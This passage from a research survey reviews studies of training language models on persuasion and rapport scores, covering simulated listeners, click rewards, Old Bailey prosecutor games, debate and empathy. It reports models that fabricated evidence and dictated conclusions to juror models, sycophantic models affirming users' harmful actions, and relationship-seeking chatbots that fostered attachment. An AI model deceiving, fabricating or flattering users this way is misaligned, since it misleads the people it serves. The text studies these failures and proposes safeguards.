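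This is partly because some models decline to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game that involved tricking someone into saying a codeword.

Refusals can also be hard to spot. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64 percent of its texts. Counting only texts that argued for the false claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across models. A safety team that treated its low overall score as a measure of ability would badly underestimate it. Training on such a score could raise it by making the model more willing to deceive, without making it more skilled at persuasion.

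### Training against a simulated listener

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, used a simulated listener's change of attitude as the reward. After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with a claim from 0 to 4. It also rates the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The agreement score is

*S* = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8.

If a listener rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, the score is 0.25. If the next argument moves both ratings to 2, the score rises to 0.5. The reward is this rise divided by the gap between the old score and 1, which is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. The same rise in score therefore gets a larger reward when the listener already half agrees.

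ToMAP, the full method, also gives the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the listener holds each one. The table shows the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, for a persuader with 3 billion parameters. Training used only the first listener.

| Persuader (Qwen2.5-3B) | Qwen2.5 as listener | Llama 3.1 as listener | Phi-4 as listener |
|---|---|---|---|
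| Before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained on the reward alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Training on the reward alone made the model more persuasive to two listeners and less persuasive to the third. ToMAP more than doubled the shift in the training listener but left the shift in Phi-4 almost unchanged. A second persuader, built on Llama 3.2, improved with all three listeners, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, if a skill can fail to carry over from one language model to another, it may also fail to carry over to people.

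Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final opinion. The experts' inferences matched the listener's stated opinion 78 percent of the time. This shows that the listener's rating fits what it wrote in the conversation, but not that the same arguments would have convinced a person.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, wanted a reward for every turn, because a single verdict at the end doesn't reveal which remark made the difference. After each reply they put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener:

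- Has the persuader shown genuine understanding of my worries?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

The program scores each turn on three questions, which cover perceived empathy, rated persuasiveness and change of belief. For each question, it takes the probability that the listener would say yes and subtracts the probability that it would say no, without waiting for a written answer. It then averages the three results and rewards the change since the previous turn. Because of the averaging, a persuader can earn this reward by making the listener feel understood without changing its belief. A larger reward at the end limits this by penalizing conversations that never reach a decision. That reward depends on whether the listener accepts the proposal and on a judge's score for strategy. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test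 scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version without the per-turn reward and 25.8 percent for the best untrained model.

Varying the listener is one way to keep a policy from learning a single listener's habits. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave simulated jurors different rules for updating their beliefs, taken from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, can be written for two possibilities as

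new odds = (old odds)^*α* × (strength of the evidence)^*β*.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. A juror who starts with a 10 percent belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence of strength 9 ends at 50 percent. With *β* at 0.5, the same evidence multiplies the odds by only 3, and the juror ends at 25 percent. Persuaders trained against a mix of such jurors changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. The mix covers some known human biases, but this doesn't establish that a juror built this way reacts to a particular sentence as a person would.

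### A reward model trained on real changes of mind

The largest study of AI persuasion used human participants rather than simulated listeners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

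The researchers then trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, called best-of-n sampling, used the score to select replies but did not change the model that wrote them.

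| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating the 9,000 most persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) compared with the older (August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Using the reward model raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that selecting among them made little difference.

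This is good evidence that the score was valid, because the reward model was trained on real changes of belief and the replies it selected then changed the beliefs of new people. Accuracy did fall, though a language model with web search checked most of the claims, and its ratings correlated 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Choosing among 12 replies is also light optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 1.6 per turn.

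The extra false claims seem to have been a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion. Persuasion came mainly from the number of factual claims, each adding about 0.3 points, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. In one condition, a large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a developer could penalize falsehoods without losing much persuasiveness. The reward included no such penalty, and accuracy fell.

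The commercial models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled people.

### Clicks as a reward

Advertisers can automatically record how people respond to ads, in the form of clicks, and they do so in huge numbers. According to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), researchers had been training ad-writing models on predicted click rates since 2019. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this approach to train AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text.

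Meta's advertisers often run several texts with the same image and audience, so a difference in clicks between them comes mostly from the words. Meta trained a reward model to predict which text got the higher click rate, then used it to train the model that writes the ads. The training penalized drift from the original model, and also length, because the ad-writing model otherwise tended to produce texts that were too long.

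In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those who had a version trained by imitation (about 3.3 percent versus 3.1 percent). The standard error implies a range from under 1 percent to about 13 percent for the increase, so a gain is likely but its size is uncertain. Some of the gain may have come from advertisers with AdLlama creating 18.5 percent more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from.

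Clicks are behavior, the last of the charity's four measures, but a click comes before any purchase and takes little effort. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which they considered too rare to train on. A misleading ad can attract clicks without producing sales. The trial tracked only clicks, views and the number of ads, so its results can't be used to tell whether the texts became less honest.

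### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where the facts are fixed. Its cases come from a collection that Cheng and colleagues built from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a numbered list of evidence, so anything a persuader adds to the list is invented. In political conversation or advertising, someone has to check each claim against real-world facts.

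A game runs as follows:

1. The prosecutor, a small Qwen model, reads the case and the evidence. Its prompt tells it to argue for conviction and to be honest about what it presents.
2. The juror, a larger Qwen model, knows the charge but can't see the list of evidence. It reads the argument and reports the probability that the defendant is guilty.
3. The two repeat this until they have completed three rounds.
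4. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for writing in the right format:

reward = (*μ*₃ − *μ*₀) + 0.1 × format score.

A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and is told to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and tested them on another 100 cases. The table shows the results with the stubborn juror.

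| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief, prosecutor with 4 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Shift in belief, prosecutor with 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

A juror that starts with a 0.1 probability of guilt can raise it by at most 0.9. After training, the supposedly stubborn juror ended at about 0.96 on average, so it could hardly have been distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

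In one case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from the pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The video could not have existed, since the court's records end in 1913. The prosecutor also distorted real items and told the juror that the evidence "now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Wei and colleagues call this last tactic belief coercion, or dictating the conclusion instead of arguing for it.

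Prosecutors trained against the neutral juror invented evidence in 73 percent of games, and those trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. The fabrication also carried over to two settings that weren't part of the training, a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient.

Wei and colleagues then analyzed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with a larger shift, adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. Inventing evidence, distorting it and dictating the conclusion were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. Both kinds raised the reward alike, so training could settle on whichever the model found first.

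### Deceiving the juror or failing to notice

An invented claim may be a lie or a mistake. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the prosecutor model whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked in two ways:

- Directly, with only the case and the evidence in front of it.
- In role, after replaying the conversation up to the moment before the false claim, with a judge who interrupts and demands a truthful answer.

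If the model labels the claim false, it can recognize the fabrication, which suggests that it deceived the juror, whereas if it labels the claim true, it apparently missed the fabrication. The method resembles MASK, which compares a model's statement under pressure with the belief it reports when asked neutrally.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, but later versions of the model were worse at recognizing the falsehoods in any given set of claims. Every version also did worse when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. Training seems to have made the model's inventions more blatant and also made the model less able to distinguish them from the record. The test is limited because a model that can spot a falsehood when questioned may not have registered it while writing.

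The same Qwen model played the juror and audited the arguments for forbidden tactics. It had the list of evidence as auditor but not as juror, which helps, but a prosecutor trained to persuade this model could still learn to write in ways that it accepts in both roles. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, with a kappa of 0.81. This is reassuring, but the reviewers could see the verdicts they were checking, and the games came from untrained prosecutors and ones trained with a penalty, not from those that had learned to fabricate most. Still, the main finding is probably safe, because fabrications as blatant as a surveillance video in a Victorian pub are easy to detect.

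### What the safeguards cost

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, first listing 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics in the prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the forbidden tactics per game by 6 percent for the smaller model and 14 percent for the larger. Training the models on clean arguments before reinforcement learning reduced them further, by up to 45 percent, but reinforcement learning on the juror's belief then undid most of the improvement. In some games, the model used forbidden tactics even though its written reasoning identified them as forbidden.

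They also trained the prosecutor to detect fabricated claims. It became nearly perfect at this but still used forbidden tactics about as often as before, so an inability to recognize fabrication was evidently not the main reason it used them.

What worked was changing the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of forbidden tactic that the auditor found.

| After 200 steps with the penalty | Forbidden tactics, 4 billion | Forbidden tactics, 8 billion | Rise in belief shift, 4 billion | Rise in belief shift, 8 billion |
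|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clean examples first | −57% | −55% | +27% | +26% |
| With clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini first | −72% | −61% | +31% | +49% |

With the penalty, the prosecutors still became more persuasive, but much less so than without it, when the larger model's shift more than doubled. The best combination balanced persuasion and honesty as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

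The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted evidence, perhaps partly because of its design. A forbidden tactic still yields a net reward if it shifts the juror's belief by more than 0.3. If an honest argument would shift the belief by 0.5 and an invented confession by 0.86, the confession still yields 0.56 after the penalty, more than the honest argument. The penalty also depends only on whether a tactic appears, so inventing a second witness adds no further penalty. Penalizing each false claim, or giving the lowest possible reward to any game with a fabrication, would remove that incentive, provided that the auditor can find the fabrications.

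### A correct score that rewards bad means

These results are partly due to a bad measure of persuasion. Telling a juror what probability to give probably works better on a language model that has to output a number than on a person, so some of the shift may reflect a quirk of the juror.

With the fabricated evidence, however, the score correctly recorded that the prosecutor had persuaded the juror. The juror's prompt stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, so a juror who believed this ought to become more confident of guilt after hearing about an incriminating note. A better simulated juror, or even a real person given the same assurance, might well have produced the same reward for the same lie.

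A score can therefore be valid for persuasiveness and still be a harmful reward, because it measures how far a belief moved but not what moved it. This problem differs from proxy failures, in which a score drifts away from the quality it stands for. In Messick's terms, the harm comes from what the developer chose to reward, not from a flaw in the measurement. Accuracy fell with a reward model trained on real people, which suggests that measuring belief change better won't help. A developer has to add something the score leaves out, such as a check on the claims. Models trained on users' approval raise a similar problem when the approval is real but the advice is harmful.

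How much dishonesty helps persuade also depends on the audience. Fabrication did not help in the British experiment, where participants had their own knowledge of politics and no promise that the chatbot was truthful. In the Old Bailey games, where the listener had no other source and had been told to trust what it heard, fabrication helped a great deal. A patient asking about an unfamiliar drug is closer to the Old Bailey listener.

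### When an opponent can answer

Rewarding persuasion can help judges find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two copies of a language model the same story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which quotations came from it. Human judges picked the correct answer 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. For LLM judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. When the researchers optimized the debaters to be more convincing, the judges became more accurate.

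That experiment selected and revised arguments without retraining the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train debaters to win, and judges were again more accurate with them. The researchers found no such benefit from training a single persuader without an opponent.

An opponent changes which tactics earn the reward. In the Old Bailey games, a defense lawyer with the same list of evidence could have pointed out that the list contains no handwritten note. The prosecutor would then lose credibility by inventing one, and the reward for fabrication would shrink or turn negative even without an auditor. Adding such a lawyer to Wei and colleagues' games would directly test this explanation.

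Debate requires an opponent with access to the same facts and enough skill to use them, and a judge with some way to tell who is right, such as the marked quotations. It helps most with questions that have a correct answer, and many political issues don't have one. Most people who talk to a persuasive chatbot also do so without an opposing system. A driver choosing motor insurance, for example, hears from the seller's system but not from a second one that could mention the cheaper policy.

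## Performed and genuine rapport

Rapport is a relation of mutual attention, trust and responsiveness between two parties. One good argument can change a stranger's mind, but rapport takes two parties and usually several conversations, so a score for a single reply can capture only part of it. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divide it into three components:

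- Mutual attentiveness: each person is absorbed in what the other says and does.
- Positivity: each feels and shows friendliness and care.
- Coordination: the two are in sync, so each responds smoothly and fairly predictably to the other.

A conversation can be well coordinated but unfriendly, as when old friends argue heatedly, or friendly but badly coordinated, as when people talk over each other to tell a newcomer a funny story. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that attention matters throughout a relationship, while positivity matters most between strangers, who look for warmth and forgive some awkwardness. People who know each other well can do without constant pleasantness, but they notice when the conversation stops running smoothly.

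A warmth score mostly measures positivity, which is easy to fake. Someone can show interest and warmth without feeling them, and the other person may feel rapport as a result. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on taking the other person's perspective and people have less conscious control over its signs. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal wrote about face-to-face behavior, where poor coordination shows in awkward pauses. A chatbot has no such pauses, so its coordination with a user has to show in what it writes, for instance in whether it responds to signs that the user is tired of advice.

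### What could make rapport genuine

A person can feel rapport with someone who is faking it, so the feeling doesn't show that the rapport is genuine. There are at least three accounts of what would show that.

The felt-state account requires both parties to feel the interest and warmth they show. The responsiveness account requires each party's behavior to depend on what is happening to the particular person they are dealing with. The service account requires each to act reliably in the other's interest. A devoted friend who never listens has the feeling but isn't responsive. A con artist is very responsive but serves only himself. A good accountant serves clients' interests for years, perhaps without feeling any warmth toward them.

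A language model could in principle be responsive and serve the user's interest even if it feels nothing. The unresolved question about sincerity is whether the model has feelings that its words could match.

### Surface and deep acting

People perform warmth too, often as part of their jobs. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose job is to be "nicer than natural", and bill collectors, who have to be nastier. In *The Managed Heart*, she distinguishes two ways to show the emotion a job requires. In surface acting, a person changes only the outward expression, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger who annoys her. In deep acting, the person tries to feel the emotion. The flight attendant might imagine that the passenger is afraid of flying, and smile because she feels sorry for him.

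Deep acting begins as a performance, but if it works, the smile is sincere in Searle's sense. Hochschild points out that people also do this in private life, where she treats it as a kind of gift. At work, it serves the company's commercial purpose. She worries that workers can become estranged from their expressions and even from their feelings.

*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis of 95 studies, found that surface acting (showing an emotion without feeling it) was associated with impaired well-being and slightly worse performance. Correlations with impaired well-being ranged from 0.39 to 0.48 for surface acting and for a mismatch between felt and required emotion. Deep acting (trying to feel the required emotion) was only weakly linked to impaired well-being and correlated 0.37 with customer satisfaction. The direction of cause is uncertain, because pleasant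 customers probably make deep acting easier, but the results don't support treating every performance as deceiving the customer.

A similar distinction may apply to a trained model. A policy that learns a set of soothing phrases resembles a surface actor. If training instead leads it to work out what the user is going through and write from that, it has changed more than its expression. The comparison is loose, since the flight attendant can draw on sympathy she already has.

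### Coaching people on the same kind of score

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, trained people roughly as developers train models. Each of 968 Americans had three short text chats with GPT-4o, which played someone with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. After the first two chats, some participants got feedback from an AI coach, some watched a short video by a communication expert, some got both and a control group got neither. An LLM judge gave credit for inviting the person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and subtracted points for unrequested advice, talk about oneself and dismissiveness.

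Participants' self-rated empathy had almost no relation to their scores, explaining at most 0.4 percent of the variation. While 87 percent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", the judge rated only 9 percent as having done so effectively.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that people feel empathy but fail to express it. That is plausible, though people aren't very good at rating their own empathy, and comforting a program may not have moved them much. Either way, the result weakens the case for treating an empathy score as a sign of felt empathy. Nobody had rewarded the participants for sympathetic phrases before the first chat, yet their scores were almost unrelated to the empathy they reported.

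The AI coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the two together by 1.26. The coached participants didn't write longer messages. But most individual gains were too small to distinguish from measurement error. Under a test that allows for this error, 22 percent of people with the AI coach improved, compared with 3 percent of the control group.

The coached participants also didn't sound more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured how far each message was from the most similar one by another participant, on a scale where 0 means the two are the same. Typical human conversations averaged 0.44. Four language models playing the supporter averaged 0.18 to 0.20, which fits the earlier finding that their empathy follows a template. The AI coach lowered participants' scores by only about 0.01, and participants copied a whole recommended phrase in 1.3 percent of chats.

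GPT-4o played the troubled person, coached the participants and scored the chats, so participants might only have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had 150 other people compare chats. These people chose the higher-scoring chat 51 percent of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73 percent at five points and 93 percent at ten. Coaching added just under three points. The researchers say this would make an observer prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies closer to 58 percent. People can therefore see the improvement, but it is modest.

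This study is the best evidence that training on expression can serve genuine concern. Doctors and therapists also train in how to express concern, and few people think less of their concern because of it. But the participants could start with a wish to comfort someone, and the coaching taught them better ways to do it. The paper states, "The remaining ingredient is sincere intent". They also had only two sessions of feedback with explanations, while a policy goes through thousands of updates that reinforce whatever scored well. None of the messages went to anyone with a real problem.

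An employer would use the score under worse conditions than a coach would. If a call center tied bonuses to an automated rating of warmth, a tired employee could earn a high rating with forced cheerfulness, because the rating can't distinguish surface acting, which is associated with strain, from deep acting. This is a prediction about automated scoring, not a finding, since the meta-analysis covers emotional labor in general. A researcher could test it by assigning some call-center teams to private coaching and others to scores that affect pay, then comparing employees' well-being and customers' satisfaction several months later. Job interviews would need a separate study, because an applicant has to keep up the performance for only an hour.

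### Two systems that send the same message

A thought experiment helps separate the three accounts. A man writes to an assistant every evening about his mother, who has just moved into a care home. Tonight he types, "First night without her. House is very quiet." Two systems would give the same reply, "That's a big change for both of you. What was it like coming home?"

One kind of system estimates how a user is doing, revises that estimate after every message and uses it to choose a reply. Another kind picks whatever reply has scored well after similar messages. While the user behaves like the average person in their position, a reader can't tell from the transcript which kind of system wrote the replies. Differences appear when the user stops behaving that way.

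| What happens later | Tracker | Reciter |
|---|---|---|
| He says he slept properly for the first time in a year | Takes up his relief | Says how sorry it is for his loss |
| He writes "all good!" the night before a meeting he has dreaded for weeks | Asks about the meeting | Shares his good mood |
| He begins to answer questions with one word | Asks fewer questions | Keeps asking, because questions score well |

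A researcher can't distinguish a tracker from a reciter by collecting more ordinary evenings, but a few unusual ones can provide strong evidence. Suppose a tracker adapts correctly on 70 percent of unusual evenings and a reciter on 20 percent. If a system adapts correctly on four out of five, that result is about 56 times as likely from a tracker as from a reciter, since (0.7/0.2)⁴ × (0.3/0.8) ≈ 56.

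A researcher could create these occasions deliberately. One way is to give the system the same final message after two different histories and check whether its reply changes in the right direction. Another is to have the system predict how users will describe their own day, and compare its accuracy with that of a program that has only data on how people usually feel in such situations. A third, adapted from work on reward-seeking, is to change the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and check whether it still attends to the user.

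Training may shrink the difference between the systems. If a judge is good enough to reward the tracker's replies on unusual evenings, the reciter must learn to track the user's state to keep its score up. The tests therefore need cases that the training judge handles badly. *RLVER*'s best model gives some reason to run these tests, because it became much better at improving simulated users' moods with no significant gain in tracking their state.

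A model can track a person without caring about him. The model that praised Mateo's worst impulses had learned to use a note about how gullible he was, so it responded to him in a way that hurt him. To test whether a model serves a person's interests, a researcher needs cases where the pleasing reply differs from the useful one. The two may differ a good deal if the man asks the assistant to agree that he needn't visit until he feels better, and what matters then is how he and his mother are doing in the spring.

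None of this would detect a feeling, because a tracker could behave the same way on every one of these evenings whether or not it felt concern.

### What happens when people know it is an AI

Raters often score AI replies higher than human ones. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. Raters found the AI replies more compassionate even when the human writers were crisis-line volunteers, and even when labels showed which reply was which. The volunteers were trained for phone calls, so their written replies may not have reflected their full skill. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's experience.

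*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) describes a review of 15 studies comparing chatbots with health professionals. Pooled results from 13 of them favored AI on perceived empathy, but the studies often used stand-ins for patients and relied heavily on unvalidated measures.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to find that their father had died, and then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They picked the human deck 57 to 62 percent of the time in three studies, yet rated the AI replies higher. AI led by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the human replies came from five undergraduates, but by only about 0.2 against more carefully selected human replies, some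 written by crisis responders. Much of the AI's reported advantage may therefore depend on who wrote the human replies.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies and some were told that a person had written theirs. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. This difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Suspecting that the person had used AI lowered the ratings.

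Perceived empathy therefore depends on more than the text, so a judge that reads only the text can't measure it fully. The pattern is plausible because a reader can check whether a reply has understood the problem, whoever wrote it, but "I feel really sad for you" has value only if the writer feels sad. EPITOME gives that sentence its highest score for emotional reaction. A developer who trains a chatbot on such a scale rewards the kind of sentence that seems to lose the most value when users know they are talking to a chatbot.

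*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) explains the loss by what empathy normally predicts. A friend who spends an evening listening will probably help next month too, so the listener's empathy changes what the other person expects of the friendship. Empathy that takes no time or effort predicts much less. In related experiments, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) found that the human effort people perceived behind a reply strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they reported.

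Wenger and colleagues' results complicate this, because their participants thought the AI had put in *more* effort than the humans. Perhaps people judge effort partly by how detailed a reply is. If so, a model can give the impression of effort without the work a person would need to write such a reply.

### Liking, wanting and well-being

Ratings of a reply don't measure how months of such replies affect a person. The most careful evidence on these effects comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humor, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model, from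 cold and formal to very intimate. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | No significant difference |
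| Feeling understood by the model | +10 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking from wanting. The warmer versions lost most of their early appeal and participants came to feel less understood, but their sadness at parting grew over the month. In 23 percent of participants, attachment rose as liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more such case occurs for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, though the statistical evidence for that figure is modest.

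The confidence interval for the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect. It doesn't rule out larger effects on people who spend hours a day with a companion app, or on people who were already in trouble. Participants assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those assigned to discuss UK policy.

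Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's theory would predict that the appeal fades. The warm versions supplied positivity, which matters most at the start, but perhaps little of the coordination that people come to expect. Novelty wearing off would also explain the decline.

The engagement figures are the most useful for developers because preference data usually comes from single conversations, where relationship-seeking looks best. A reward trained on such data would overstate the long-term appeal of relationship-seeking nearly threefold. A moderate level of relationship-seeking was the most appealing, and by the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already much of the way to that level.

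If a survey found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, it would be hard to tell whether AI friendship was making them lonelier, lonely people were turning to AI, or something else, such as a recent move, was causing both. The randomized trial found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on its measures of loneliness and social connection, which is some evidence against a strong short-term effect. But its participants were adults who hadn't chosen their chatbot.

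### Agreement that weakens other relationships

A chatbot can also affect a user's rapport with other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, including when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it.

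The 2025 preprint of the same title also reports that sycophancy raised users' trust. Trust is part of rapport, so a developer who measured rapport by asking users how much they trusted the assistant would reward the version that was worse for users' relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that sycophancy also makes conversations with other people feel worse.

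In the interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 12 participants raised concerns about sycophancy. One called instant feedback without judgment "sort of addicting", and another thought that isolated people would use the system more and become more isolated. These are worries rather than measured effects, but they show that users can distrust their own enjoyment of a reply, and a thumbs-up can't record that distrust.

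### Felt concern, benefit and deception

Perry (2023) states one view in the title *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. If empathy matters because somebody feels it, better wording won't help, and the label experiments suggest that many people care who wrote the words. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* replies that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude to the empathizer. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it. This is a fair objection to treating label effects as proof that empathy must be felt, but it doesn't show that empathy has value without feeling, since the parent does feel it. The coaching study provides a better objection, which is that concern a person feels but fails to express doesn't comfort anyone, so feeling concern can't be all that matters.

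*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, defends a view centered on the recipient. It acknowledges serious pitfalls but argues that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without some human biases. Wenger and colleagues add that AI doesn't tire of listening and is available almost anywhere. When someone has nobody else to call, it seems perverse to object that the comfort isn't real. But anyone who holds this view has to show that people benefit, and a high rating straight after a reply isn't enough. In the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after each conversation, but the effect faded and their emotional health was no better at the end of the month. A developer who takes the view seriously would have to measure users' well-being over months and accept that the warmer model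 may not be better for them.

A third objection is that the appearance of empathy deceives people, whatever its benefits. Knowing at the start that they are talking to a program doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this, although participants in several of these studies liked the replies anyway. Participants in the four-week trial still saw their model, on average, as more of a tool than a friend, but those with relationship-seeking versions placed it 14 points out of 100 closer to "friend" than those with the colder versions did. By the end of the month, they also believed more strongly, by 5 points, that AI systems really are conscious, though whether that belief is false is open to debate.

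The trial also found that, among participants whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version still thought it more personalized to them, by 13 points. Participants easily noticed when their model did have memory, but this made little difference to how much they liked it. So a user's sense of being known is poor evidence that a model is keeping track of them, and rewarding that sense could teach a model to produce it without keeping track. A developer could avoid some of this by giving no credit for claims of feeling or lived experience, while still rewarding good questions. The trial gives little reason to think that users would find the resulting model less helpful.
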